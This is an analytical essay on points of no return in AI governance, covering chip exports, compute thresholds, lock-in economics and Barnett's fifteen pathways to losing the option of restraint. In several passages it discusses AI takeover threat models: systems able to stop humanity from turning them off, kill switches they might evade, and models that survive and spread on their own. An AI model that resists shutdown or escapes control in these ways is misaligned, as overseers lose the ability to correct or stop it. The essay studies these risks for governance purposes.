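# Points of no return in AI governance: how to tell when infrastructure choices become hard to reverse

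## What a point of no return is and how to state one

A point of no return is the last moment at which starting to undo a choice would still succeed. In AI governance, which is how governments, companies and international bodies direct the development and use of artificial intelligence, many choices are about infrastructure. Infrastructure includes the specialised chips that do the computing, the data centres that house and power them, the finished models, and the services that hospitals, banks or ministries build on those models. It also includes the records, inspections and sensors through which a government could learn what the chips are doing. A company that sells chips abroad, or a ministry that moves its casework onto an AI service, can usually undo that choice cheaply at the start. Later, undoing it may cost a fortune or be impossible.

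An AI chip is a processor built to multiply large grids of numbers, many at a time. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. A large data centre holds tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, connected by a network fast enough for them to work on a single job.

Often that job is training, the process that produces a model. The developer runs large amounts of text, images or other data through the chips, which gradually adjust billions of internal numbers until the model's answers improve. The finished numbers, called the model's weights, are stored in a file that people can copy like any other. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question, write a program or sort a benefits claim. Training a leading model occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, while one copy of the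 finished model typically runs on a handful of servers or fewer.

Governments that want restraint, meaning to slow, steer or halt AI development, tend to look to compute, the processing power that training and inference use, because the alternatives are harder to control. Ideas spread through papers and conversation, skilled people change employers, and weights can be copied in minutes. Officials can count chips, only a few companies can make them, and 100,000 of them draw something like 150 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Control over chips is imperfect, since better methods keep lowering the compute that a given capability needs, but it is the best physical control anyone has found. It weakens with every chip that leaves the reach of a government that might one day want to exercise that control.

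### An older worry

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the general problem, which he called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its social consequences well enough to know what needs controlling. By the time the harm shows, the technology is part of the economy and "change has become expensive, difficult and time-consuming" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018).

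Sunk money is one reason a technology becomes harder to control over time. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that people and institutions also adjust their behaviour around a new technology, and that groups with an interest in keeping it form and obstruct control. A government that acts late therefore faces both higher costs and new opponents.

How strict the dilemma is remains open to dispute. *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that it is not a dilemma, and Collingridge's own wording, as quoted there, leaves some room for that view because it describes late control as "costly and slow", not impossible. Knowledge of the harm grows over time, while changing course gets harder. One way to put the disagreement is to ask whether there is a period when people know enough to act and can still do so. If there is, the problem is one of timing, and a decision-maker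 needs to know when that period ends. If there isn't, the decision-maker has to act on a guess.

### Five items

"Have we passed the point of no return on AI chips?" has no answer as it stands. Two people could agree on every fact about the chip trade and still give opposite replies, because one is thinking of a seizure and the other of a treaty. To make the claim checkable, somebody has to supply five things:

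1. Who would reverse the choice. Nvidia, the United States, and the United States together with the country that hosts the chips have very different powers.
2. What they would restore. This may be the former state (the chips are back in a warehouse at home) or an equivalent function (the chips are still abroad, but nobody can use them for the purpose that worried the seller).
3. By when.
4. At what cost, counting money, lost services and damaged relations.
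5. With what probability of success.

The action that meets this description is the reversal. With the items in place the definition fits on one line. Let $P(t)$ be the probability that the stated actor, starting at time $t$, restores the stated thing by the deadline and within the cost. Let $\varepsilon$ be the decision-maker's risk tolerance, the chance of failure that he or she accepts. Then the point of no return is

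$$t^* = \max\{\,t : P(t) \ge 1-\varepsilon\,\}.$$

A ministry that accepts a 5% chance of failure therefore has an earlier point of no return than one that accepts 50%, for the same chips and ship. The time $t$ is when the reversal starts. If the chips have to be home by 31 December and getting them home takes seven months, the reversal has to start by the end of May.

In *The date of AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo defined the point of no return for an AI takeover as the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He stressed that this could come years before any AI holds political power. In one of his examples, a developer still controls a very capable system, but nobody knows how to make such a system safe, rivals will soon build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them. In another, weak AI systems are already making so much money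 that political opposition blocks any slowdown. Kokotajlo conceded that people's influence over the risk might decline over several years, and might already be declining. This raises the objection that a gradual decline has no single point of no return.

There may well be no natural threshold. $P(t)$ can decline smoothly for a decade, and $t^*$ is just the time when it crosses a line that the decision-maker drew. If the decision-maker draws the line elsewhere, the date moves. A legal blood-alcohol limit is also a chosen line, and courts can still apply it. But a claim about a point of no return must state the line, because examining the chips alone can't determine the date.

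### One sale of chips, three reversals

Suppose a company agrees to sell 100,000 AI chips to a data centre in another country. The chips leave port on 1 June, and the data centre starts up on 1 September. The following summer, the exporting government regrets the sale. What would it mean to undo the sale at that point?

It could mean recovering the chips. A full statement might be that the exporting government, with the host government's help, has at least a 90% probability of taking at least 95,000 of the chips out of the buyer's hands within 180 days of deciding to, for no more than $4 billion. At $30,000 a chip, buying them all back costs $3 billion, which leaves $1 billion for compensation and freight. Before 1 June the exporting government doesn't need to recover any chips, because it can block the shipment and pay a penalty. After that, recovery depends almost entirely on the host government's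 help. If the host sides with the buyer, $P$ can drop from 90% to almost zero in an afternoon, even if no chips have moved. If the host stays friendly, recovery may remain possible for years, until the buyer resells the chips to people who can't be traced.

It could also mean controlling what the chips do while leaving them where they are. The goal is then an equivalent function, such as ensuring that nobody uses them for a training run above an agreed size. The tools include inspectors, location verification (checking where a chip physically is) and a contract under which the seller operates the data centre and can lock the buyer out. Most of these have to be in place early. If the seller shipped the chips without such controls or contract terms, somebody must later fit the controls on the buyer's premises, with the buyer watching. If the seller kept the keys, control can last as long as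 the keys work, perhaps well after physical recovery has become hopeless.

Or the government may want to remove the capability that the buyer gained, and here the time runs out much faster. Assume that each chip can do $10^{15}$ operations a second and that a training run achieves 40% of that. All together the chips do

$$10^5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 = 4 \times 10^{19}$$

operations a second, or about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ a day. A run of $10^{26}$ operations, the size above which California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to a model, takes 29 days. By 30 September the buyer can have a finished set of weights, and an engineer can copy them to a drive in another building the same evening. From then on, shipping every chip home leaves the model where it is. The government would have to find and delete all the copies, and it could never be sure that it had found the last one.

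Leaving aside sabotage and force, the dates on which each reversal closes look roughly like this:

| Reversal | Exporting government alone | With the host government's help |
|---|---|---|
| Recover the chips | 1 June, when the ship leaves | Years later, when the owner scatters or resells them |
| Control their use | 1 June, unless the seller kept the keys | Whenever the host stops admitting inspectors |
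| Remove the capability | 1 June, unless the seller kept the keys | About 30 September, less the time it takes to act |

By the summer when the regret sets in, it is too late to reverse the decision about the model, but it may not be too late for the chips. The right-hand column is also much more favorable than the left, which suggests that in a case like this, relations with the host matter more than most clauses in the contract.

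Capability is a matter of degree. Without the chips, the buyer can run fewer copies of the model and will struggle to train its successor. If the government settles for preventing the buyer from training the next model, rather than ensuring that it no longer has the current one, the point of no return comes later, even though the facts are the same. And if the buyer spent the year running models that anyone can download, it has no special capability to remove.

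### Hard and soft points of no return

The chip sale example assumes that somebody wants to reverse the sale. In *AI Timelines and Points of no return*, a 2025 essay on LessWrong (a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place), Gabriel Alfour distinguishes a hard point of no return from a soft one. The hard point is when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. The soft point is when people will no longer want to turn them off, for instance because the systems are too entangled with the economy, the military, geopolitics or people's romantic lives. He thinks the soft point is underrated, about as irrecoverable as the hard one, and quite likely to come first.

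The five items show how a hard point of no return differs from a soft one. Past a hard point, an attempt at reversal fails because the system resists it, even if all of humanity takes part with an unlimited budget. Past a soft point, an attempt might well succeed, but it would require greater sacrifices than anyone in a position to act will accept. This second condition is usually called lock-in.

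Nobody can say with confidence how far off the hard point is. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) described companies building emergency brakes for their own systems and noted that no single button would stop one. A company can turn off individual servers, but a strong system runs across many machines, and researchers do not yet know whether people could stop one that was designed to evade them. Nobody therefore knows how to measure $P(t)$ for this reversal, even for today's $t$.

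Evidence about the soft point is easier to find and easier to overinterpret. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, then brought it back for paying customers because so many people liked it. Users did block a shutdown, but they did so because they preferred one chatbot to its replacement, which is much weaker than a whole society being unable to face doing without chatbots.

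A commenter on the essay asked how the absence of political will can be a point of no return when political will fluctuates. It is absent today but might appear next year and then vanish again. The commenter suggested ways it could come back. Xi Jinping might decide that superintelligence has to be stopped, order a secret study of feasible ways to do it, and line China up behind the policy. Or mass unemployment might bring anti-AI parties into office through ordinary elections.

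Alfour replied that he had worded the idea badly. He meant a state in which there is permanently too little will to govern, because everything is so captive that no independent will remains.

This answers the logical objection, and it changes what to look for. Better signs that the soft point has passed would be a regulator that can no longer hire anyone who isn't paid by the industry, or a parliament that could not act on a change in public opinion. A poll in which few voters want to restrict AI is not such a sign. However, it is hard to tell whether an institution's capture is permanent or temporary. Institutions have recovered from capture before, and the two conditions probably look alike from the inside.

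At a soft point of no return, the will to reverse a choice may still come back, but it is unlikely to come back early enough for someone to start the reversal and finish it by the closing date, the date by which a reversal must be complete if it is to work. Suppose the will to shut a system down returns at random, on average once in ten years. If the reversal has to begin within two years to be of any use, the chance that the will returns in time is $1 - e^{-0.2}$, about 18%. If it can begin any time within twenty years, the chance is $1 - e^{-2}$, about 86%. So the commenter is right that will can come back, but this may be little help to anyone with a short deadline.

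A more specific version of the soft point concerns skills. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" for institutions that hand their work to AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people do. Before the threshold, an institution can still find the resources to rebuild its human expertise. Beyond it, rebuilding would take investment so large and sustained that it competes directly with the AI systems already doing the work, and no institution acting rationally would pay. The threshold depends on how fast the AI improves, how deeply the institution has delegated, and how the loss of skill is spread across its layers. The proposal is a research question, and the paper gives no estimate for any real institution. Still, its account of the difficulty is plausible, because an institution could still rehire people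 but would never find it worth the expense in any particular year's budget.

### Irreversible harms and Silicon Boundaries

Two other attempts to define the threshold appeared in March 2026, and they measure different things.

Sushil Duseja (2026), in *Beyond Remediation*, calls a harm "effectively irreversible" when "restoration to functional equivalence is not feasible within governance-relevant time horizons". This definition covers two of the five items, what must be restored and by when. It leaves the actor, the cost and the probability implicit in the word "feasible", which is where most arguments would start. Functional equivalence is still a useful standard, because a test that required exact restoration would class nearly everything as irreversible. Nobody can put a society back exactly as it was before a wave of false news stories, for example.

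Duseja applies the definition to misinformation, AI-generated defamation and large-scale job loss. After comparing the EU's AI Act with American, British and OECD frameworks, Duseja proposes adding an explicit threshold, the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline. A harm crosses it if it meets three conditions: no intervention can restore what was there, the harm alters trust or standing across many decisions, and it spreads faster than any central correction. Under this proposal, the response depends on the type of harm. Repairable harms are handled through ordinary remedies. Local but irreversible harms fall under strict liability, so the producer pays regardless of fault. Systemic harms require design precautions, such as human oversight that leaves a record or labels showing where content came from. Job losses that occur because the product works as intended are handled through economic policy.

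This sorts harms, but a harm can be irreversible when the choice that led to it is not. A company can withdraw a chatbot within an hour, while a rumour the chatbot started lasts for years. Conversely, the chips in the hypothetical sale might be impossible to recover and never hurt anyone. A decision-maker who asks only whether the harm is reversible will miss this second case, in which the seller loses an option that might have mattered later.

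Thomä and Caldecott (2026) work on a larger scale in *Silicon Boundaries*. They borrow the idea of planetary boundaries from environmental science and define Silicon Boundaries as thresholds at which the contribution of AI and related technologies to instability in society outweighs their benefits. They list more than thirty boundaries in nine categories, from shared facts and mental health to financial stability. They have not yet quantified any of them, and they say the science is unsettled.

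Such a boundary marks where AI's harms begin to outweigh its benefits. The announcement, Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), implies that it is a point of no return, but it doesn't meet the definition because a society might cross it and come back. Thomä and Caldecott themselves acknowledge that crossings may be temporary and that only some set off an irreversible change. A country could also pass a point of no return while AI was still doing it more good than harm, which would make the moment very easy to miss.

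The idea in Thomä's announcement remarks that carries over better is that the boundaries move. Stronger regulation, sound institutions and alternatives to the technology push them further away, and weak institutions bring them closer. The point of no return for the chip sale moves in the same way whenever relations with the host country improve or worsen.

One of the items Thomä and Caldecott list under rights and consent is directly about infrastructure. It covers AI agents that run on blockchains or other distributed systems with no single point of deactivation, an arrangement they call "effectively irrevocable". The first line of the five-item statement names who would reverse the choice, but with no operator to serve with an order, there may be nobody to name. If so, the point of no return falls before the launch.

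## What makes an infrastructure choice hard to reverse

Once decision-makers have stated which reversal they mean, they need to find out what makes it less likely to succeed. In the chip sale, more money might have brought back the chips but not the copied model. Anyone who calls a choice irreversible should therefore be able to explain what makes it irreversible.

Seven mechanisms account for most cases in which an AI infrastructure choice becomes hard to reverse: copying, physical spread, sunk capital, increasing returns to adoption, lost skills and alternatives, legal commitments, and organised interests. Copying and physical spread take away the means of reversing a choice. The other five usually make people unwilling to reverse it, even though they still could.

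### Copying and physical spread

Copying is the quickest of the seven. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, and a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a phone. Even a secret model exists in more than one copy, because during training the developer holds the weights on many chips and saves intermediate versions. A developer that deleted every copy would have no way to prove it to a rival state.

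How hard it is to reverse the release of a model's weights depends on who holds copies and whether anyone could list those holders. While the weights are only on the developer's own servers, a court order can cover every copy. If a few partners also have copies, the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further, but they would struggle to verify that they had. Once the public can download the weights, the authorities can no longer stop the spread. After that, the only way to regain some control is through the chips that could run the model, and the model needs only a few. A copied model falls behind newer ones over time, but it doesn't become less dangerous.

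Chips spread more slowly, because a factory has to make each one, and most of the world's AI computing power still sits in relatively few large data centres. The absolute number of chips that nobody can locate is a better sign that reversal is getting harder than the share that officials can locate. Suppose there are 10 million AI chips and officials can account for 98% of them. The missing 200,000 are twice as many as in the hypothetical sale, and anyone who gathered them in one place could complete that buyer's training run in about two weeks. Growth in the number of small buyers and of resales without paperwork is also a sign that reversal is getting harder.

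Inspections and buy-backs can reduce the number of untracked chips. The number can also fall as old chips fail or become too slow to be worth their electricity, provided that somebody tracks the new ones. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold, because so few factories make them.

### Sunk capital

Capital is sunk when its owner can't get it back by stopping. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis explain in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that such owners keep old equipment as long as running it costs less than buying and running the new. Suppose an old data centre costs $60 million a year to run, while a better design would cost $50 million a year to run and another $30 million a year to pay for the building. The owner keeps the old one because it costs $20 million a year less. Someone building from scratch would choose the better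 design, because the old design would also need $30 million a year for its building, bringing its total to $90 million a year.

An owner who has already paid for a data centre will fight an order to close it much harder than a developer would fight the cancellation of a planned one, and will ask for more compensation. A choice is becoming harder to reverse when planned spending turns into construction and when projects take on long-dated debt, especially if the lenders are pension funds that a government would hesitate to hurt. Investors who counted on continued progress in AI will lose money if progress stops, even if every existing data centre stays open.

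Infrastructure choices become easier to reverse as equipment depreciates. The chips in a data centre need replacing after some years, while the building and its power connection last for decades. Changing course costs less just before the owner buys new chips than it does a year later, because less of the money is sunk.

### Increasing returns to adoption

Some technologies improve for each user as more people adopt them, an effect economists call increasing returns to adoption. For example, programmers write tools for the chips that most of their colleagues use, which attracts more users and more tools. Rival suppliers of AI chips and software take this into account when they compete. Increasing returns are a common source of path dependence, meaning that earlier choices affect which later choices are available or easy.

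The standard model of lock-in comes from Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), sets out the mechanics. Two technologies, A and B, compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the users prefer A and half prefer B.

Take a user who prefers B. To this user A is worth $a$ and B is worth $b$ before anyone has adopted either, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds $s$ to its value. If $n_A$ people have adopted A and $n_B$ have adopted B, the user picks A when

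$$a + s\,n_A > b + s\,n_B, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad n_A - n_B > \frac{b-a}{s}.$$

With $b-a = 10$ and $s = 0.5$, the threshold is a lead of 20. Once A leads by 21, even people who prefer B choose A. Everyone else was already choosing A, so its lead can only grow. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online explanation, calls this "a point of no return".

Before that, A's lead is equally likely to go up or down by one with each arrival. Assume that users who prefer A also have a preference of 10 and the same $s$. Then the first option to lead by 21 wins for good. From a lead of $d$, A's chance of winning is $(d+21)/42$, which is 50% from an even start and 74% from a lead of 10. From an even start, it takes $21^2 = 441$ adopters on average before one side has won. If each adopter added 1 instead of 0.5, a lead of 11 would be enough to win, and the average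 would fall to $11^2 = 121$. Doubling the benefit each adopter adds therefore shortens the period in which the outcome can still be changed easily by almost three-quarters.

Arthur concluded that a small subsidy to the losing technology achieves nothing, while a large one can drive the winner out. With the same numbers as before, a government that wants B to win might pay 15 to each new user who picks it. Users who prefer B would then choose it as long as A's lead, $d$, is no more than 50, and users who prefer A would also choose B once the lead is below 10. When the lead is from 10 to 50, the coin tosses again decide the outcome, and the chance that B wins is $(51-d)/42$.

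A government with a risk tolerance of 10% must therefore start paying while A's lead is 13 or less. A government that accepts even odds can wait until the lead is 30. The market locks in at a lead of 21, so the first government's point of no return comes before lock-in and the second's comes after it. Both must keep paying until B leads by 21 and no longer needs help.

The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that users can't wait because their old equipment has just worn out, that they keep what they choose, and that they benefit from earlier adopters but not later ones. It also assumes that nobody owns A or B, so nobody can cut the price to win customers, and that the benefit added by each new adopter never dwindles. Arthur showed that if this benefit does dwindle, both technologies may survive. He also gave examples of technologies sharing a market: two kinds of cotton-spinning machine coexisted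 into the 1920s because mills had access to different grades of cotton, and hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as engineers use up the good dam sites. A cloud company's costs may likewise rise if it has so many customers that it runs short of electricity, and it may then lose some of them.

A clear sign that returns to adoption are making a choice hard to reverse is that new customers buy from the larger supplier even though they would prefer the smaller one. Anything that lets users of one technology benefit from the other, such as a common file format or a translation tool, weakens this effect by making earlier adopters' choices matter less. If such a tool halves $s$ to 0.25 in the example, the threshold doubles to 40.

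### The dispute over path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices shape later ones, but they dispute that markets therefore get stuck with the wrong thing. The early choice may have been as good as any other, like parting one's hair on the left, or it may have turned out badly in a way nobody could have known. They count a lock-in as a failure only if it was remediable, meaning that someone could feasibly have recognised and reached a better outcome, costs included, and it still didn't happen.

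They tested this on a numerical example of Arthur's, in which the first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B, but B becomes better once enough people use it. If users know the figures and expect a large market, they can all choose B from the start. If nobody knows the figures, choosing A is reasonable. The choice is a remediable mistake only if someone knows that B is better and fails to profit from that knowledge. They argue that an owner would usually step in, and illustrate this by recasting the example as a contest between two cities for 100 firms. The landowner in city B could afford to spend up to 2,090 on attracting early arrivals, against 1,450 for the landowner in city A, because city B will be worth more when it is full.

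Their historical case is video recorders. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling the rival VHS system, which had a larger cassette and could record for four hours, and within months it was outselling Betamax. Betamax's early lead did not decide the outcome, and on their account the better product for most buyers won. The online explanation of Arthur's model still lists VHS as an inferior technology that locked in. *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein, 2009) adds a laboratory study in which sixty rounds of platform competition never left the subjects stuck on the inferior platform, even when it had a large head start. The study is evidence against lock-in among people who can switch by making a different choice in the next round, but it is weaker evidence about a ministry that would have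 to retrain its staff.

The economic historian Paul David, who had made the QWERTY keyboard the best-known example of lock-in, replied to his critics in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999). Another sceptic, Deirdre McCloskey, had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists didn't adopt a better keyboard if one existed. David answered that such arguments are circular because they assume that markets correct their failures. The most profitable choice for one firm, given what everyone else uses, can differ from the best choice for all firms together. He also asked why only one side should have to measure the loss from lock-in, when nobody had shown that it was small.

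David's standard for proving path dependence is fairly modest. One must show that several stable paths were open at some juncture, and that whatever selected one of them gave little weight to the consequences that matter now. Showing that the market failed takes a further argument. Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that QWERTY was a deliberate design, but that alone does not refute David by this standard, because a deliberate designer may still ignore what typists will need a century later. Arthur's claim is limited too. He writes in *Increasing Returns*, on his website, that the winner "need not be the best" and may owe its position partly to chance, so the best technology could still often win.

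The critics are right that a choice can last because it was a good one, and a government should check this before it pays to reverse anything. But a choice can pass the point of no return whether or not it was a mistake. A sale of chips can be sensible given everything known at the time and still be impossible to undo when the facts change. Liebowitz and Margolis's remedy also depends on an owner who profits from the better outcome, as the landowner in city B does by collecting rent. Nobody profits in this way from preserving a government's ability to stop a dangerous training run ten years from now.

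### Skills, laws and organised interests

When an organisation hands work to an AI service, the people who used to do it leave or forget how, and the organisation moves closer to the reversibility threshold described in the work on policy myopia. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) gives three earlier signs that a system is becoming infrastructure. Other organisations arrange their work around it, people need access to it to take part, and replacing it would cause serious disruption. Two simpler checks for a single office are when staff last did a full day's work without the system and whether any other supplier still bids for the contract. Regular practice without the system preserves the skills, as does giving part of the work to a second supplier.

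Staff also hold skills collectively. *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (David, 1994) compares an organisation's communication channels and codes to long-lived machinery. A hospital's staff learn its forms, abbreviations and order of work over years, and what they learn is of little use elsewhere. Each also follows the procedure because they expect the others to. Even if a hospital rehired all its old clerks, they might no longer know how to work together.

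Legal commitments are easier to examine because they are written down. A contract states its notice period and penalties, so a lawyer can often work out the lead time (the time from deciding on a reversal to completing it) in an afternoon. Longer terms, missing exit clauses and promises to compensate investors for a change in the law make a commitment harder to reverse. An expiry date makes it easier, as does renegotiation if the other side wants something new. A legislature can usually override a contract, but it may have to pay compensation, and later investors will be more wary.

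Organised interests make infrastructure choices harder to reverse. AI companies already lobby against regulation, and Barnett expects them to spend more on lobbying against restraint and to use their own AI systems to persuade people. He cites a documented case of an AI company apparently paying for an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. Signs of this resistance include growing lobbying budgets and, less obviously, the number of towns that depend on a data centre for tax income, because their representatives will defend it without being lobbied.

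Opponents can also organise. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises recent scenarios of gradual human disempowerment for including only the feedback that makes things worse. In these scenarios, societies move towards catastrophe without serious resistance, whereas Jedlička expects conflict and countermobilisation to slow or redirect the process. Barnett partly agrees, noting that job losses or misuse could turn the public against further development. The existence of a powerful industry is therefore weaker evidence that a choice can no longer be reversed than the existence of a copied file.

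Politics may not correct itself as well as markets do. In an encyclopaedia entry, Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical support for lock-in to inferior options in private markets, but said that less was known outside them. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that increasing returns are common in politics and the correctives are weak. No competitor takes over from a badly designed ministry, politicians rarely stay in office long enough to benefit from a costly repair, and constitutions often deliberately make existing rules hard to change. Herrera cites Pierson for the finding that early paths can become difficult to reverse once institutions and organisations have absorbed them. If Pierson is right, a government should expect its own arrangements to outlast the reasons for them more often than a company's purchases do.

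### How the mechanisms combine: Barnett's table

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which favours halting frontier AI development. In his paper, he asks how governments could lose the option of restraint, which he assumes would be based on a proposed international agreement. States would prohibit training runs above a compute threshold. They would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and limit research that makes the threshold less effective, such as work on more efficient training. Each state would let others verify that it complied. People could keep using existing models.

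He lists 15 pathways by which such a regime could become infeasible and rates how reversible each one is.

| Rating | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse (5) | Continued progress in training methods; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; release of such a model; release of models that can survive and spread on their own |
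| Difficult (6) | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production; training spread across many small clusters; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI and support for it; geopolitical change |
| Reversible (4) | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; AI companies' influence; states' refusal of international verification; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it could itself cause a catastrophe, if it could substantially help to build such a model, or if somebody could modify it into either kind.

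Most of the entries rated almost impossible to reverse involve information. Nobody can make researchers forget a better training method, and such methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by an estimated 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The entries rated reversible, such as refusal of inspections, depend mainly on what governments and companies are willing to do. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring under nuclear arms treaties despite deep mistrust.

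The table also marks which pathways can cause or worsen others. Eight pathways can directly cause the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, which can in turn cause its release. Three of the four "reversible" pathways can directly cause something Barnett rates as harder to reverse. For example, if states refuse inspections, restrictions on research may fail, and researchers may then publish a method that makes the compute threshold useless. Even if a later summit brought the inspectors back, the method would stay published.

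These ratings are Barnett's own judgement rather than measurements, and another expert could defend different ones. He writes that widespread proliferation of chips might be effectively irreversible, but in his table he rates losing track of existing chips as only difficult. This may be partly because the table entry also covers chips in hidden facilities, a problem he considers easier to remedy given enough political will. He advises acting early because, he says, nobody can see the thresholds in advance.

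Jedlička's complaint about one-sided feedback also applies here. The table has letters for "causes" and "exacerbates" but none for a pathway that makes another less likely, although the release of a dangerous model might well frighten reluctant states into accepting inspections. The ratings also describe the loss of only one kind of restraint. If training compute thresholds failed, a government that wanted to rely on legal liability, and would accept less assurance in return, could still keep most of its policy.

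## How to estimate the last date for acting

Barnett rated how hard each loss of control would be to repair, but a government that wants to keep its options open also needs to know the last date it can act. The last date for starting a reversal is the closing date $C$ minus the lead time $L$, as with the chips that had to be home by 31 December.

Estimating a lead time means listing the steps and working out which can overlap. If a government wants to monitor every large data centre, it might need six months to pass a law, nine to fit the equipment and three to check it. The lead time is 18 months if the steps run one after another, and shorter if manufacturers start on the equipment while the law is still in draft. The lead time starts at the decision to act, so if a parliament expects to debate for eight months before deciding, the debate has to open eight months before the latest date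 on which the steps can start.

Usually nobody knows $C$ or $L$ exactly. A reversal that starts at time $t$ finishes at $t+L$, and it works if it finishes by $C$. Its chance of success is therefore

$$P(t) = \Pr(t + L \le C).$$

This is the $P(t)$ from the definition of a point of no return. Subtracting a best guess of $L$ from a best guess of $C$ gives a date when acting has roughly even odds of success, so it is suitable only if that risk of failure is acceptable.

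### A date for climate policy

Climate scientists have made this calculation with far better data than anyone has for AI. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) asked how late the world could start cutting emissions and still have a chosen probability of keeping warming in 2100 below a limit. They formally define the point of no return as the first starting year that is too late, rather than the last that works. They fitted a simple climate model with random variation to the results of much larger models, then ran it thousands of times. In these runs, emissions grow by 1% a year until action starts, and then the share of energy from renewable sources rises from 14% by a fixed number of percentage points each year.

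For a limit of 2 K, meaning 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures, they found these dates:

| Rise in the renewable share | 50% chance | 67% chance | 90% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 2040 | 2035 | 2026 | 2022 |
| 5 points a year | 2050 | 2045 | 2036 | 2032 |
| To 100% at once | 2056 | 2051 | 2042 | 2038 |

At 2 points a year and a 67% chance of success, the latest start date is 2035. Raising the pace to 5 points delays it to 2045. At the slower pace, cutting the risk tolerance from 33% to 5% brings the date forward to 2022, which has passed. The bottom row is a physical extreme in which the whole world changes its energy supply overnight, which would still have to happen by 2051 for a 67% chance. For the stricter limit of 1.5 K, the slower policy could not reach a 90% chance however early it began.

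Aengenheyster and colleagues describe their dates as robust to within a few years, which is true for most of their parameters but not for the most influential one, which scales the warming effect of emissions. Changing it by 10% moved the 2051 date by six to eight years. Measuring warming from an earlier baseline, which adds 0.13 K to past warming, also moved one of the 1.5 K dates from 2022 to 2016.

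A half-finished energy transition still prevents some warming, but a half-finished system for monitoring AI chips may prevent nothing if a developer can use the chips that aren't monitored yet. In the example that follows, a reversal therefore counts only when it is complete.

### A date for a compute threshold

A training compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, recommend using one as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it as algorithms improve. The agreement that Barnett analyses depends much more on its threshold, because small clusters of chips would go unmonitored. The agreement fails once somebody can train a dangerous model on one of these clusters.

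Suppose a government has left small clusters unmonitored and could undo this by extending monitoring to them. All the inputs here are illustrative. A dangerous model needs 100 times the compute that the largest unmonitored cluster can supply in a six-month run. Better methods divide the compute needed by a factor $g$ each year, so after $T$ years the model needs $100/g^T$ times what the cluster can supply. The way back closes when this ratio reaches 1:

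$$C = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln g}.$$

For $g$ of 3, 6 and 60, the closing date is 4.2, 2.6 and 1.1 years away. With a lead time of 1.5 years, the last date to start is 2.7 years away if $g$ is 3 and 1.1 years away if $g$ is 6. If $g$ is 60, that date passed 0.4 years ago.

If the three rates are equally likely, a government that starts within 1.1 years has a two-thirds chance of success, and starting sooner does not improve those odds. If it starts later than that, the chance drops to one-third, and after 2.7 years it drops to zero. A government that accepts at most a 5% risk of failure has already passed its point of no return.

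Planning around the average of the three closing dates would cut a government's chance of acting in time from two-thirds to one-third. The average is 2.63 years, which puts the latest start date 1.13 years away. At the 6× rate, that is three weeks too late.

Shortening the lead time can make success possible when even starting today would otherwise be too late. If the government could extend monitoring in one year instead of 1.5, the last start at the 60× rate would be about six weeks from now, and a government that began before then would succeed at all three rates. Uncertainty about the lead time can make the deadline earlier. Suppose the lead time is equally likely to be one year or two, whatever the rate of progress. The average is still 1.5 years, but a government that wants a two-thirds chance of success has to start within seven months instead of 13.

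The largest unmonitored cluster may also grow. If its compute increases by a factor $h$ each year, the two trends multiply:

$$C = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln g + \ln h}.$$

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3× a year, and concludes that monitoring has to start broad or keep expanding. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives about 1.5×. An owner with a fixed budget could expand their computing power at about that rate. Budgets are also growing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Data Insights* that total compute capacity grew 2.6× in a year. Unmonitored compute is hard to measure, so this section uses 2.6× for the case in which it grows as fast as the total.

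The table gives the last start in years from now, with a minus sign where it has passed.

| Efficiency gain a year | Cluster stays the same size | Cluster grows 1.3× a year | Cluster grows 2.6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 6× | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 60× | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

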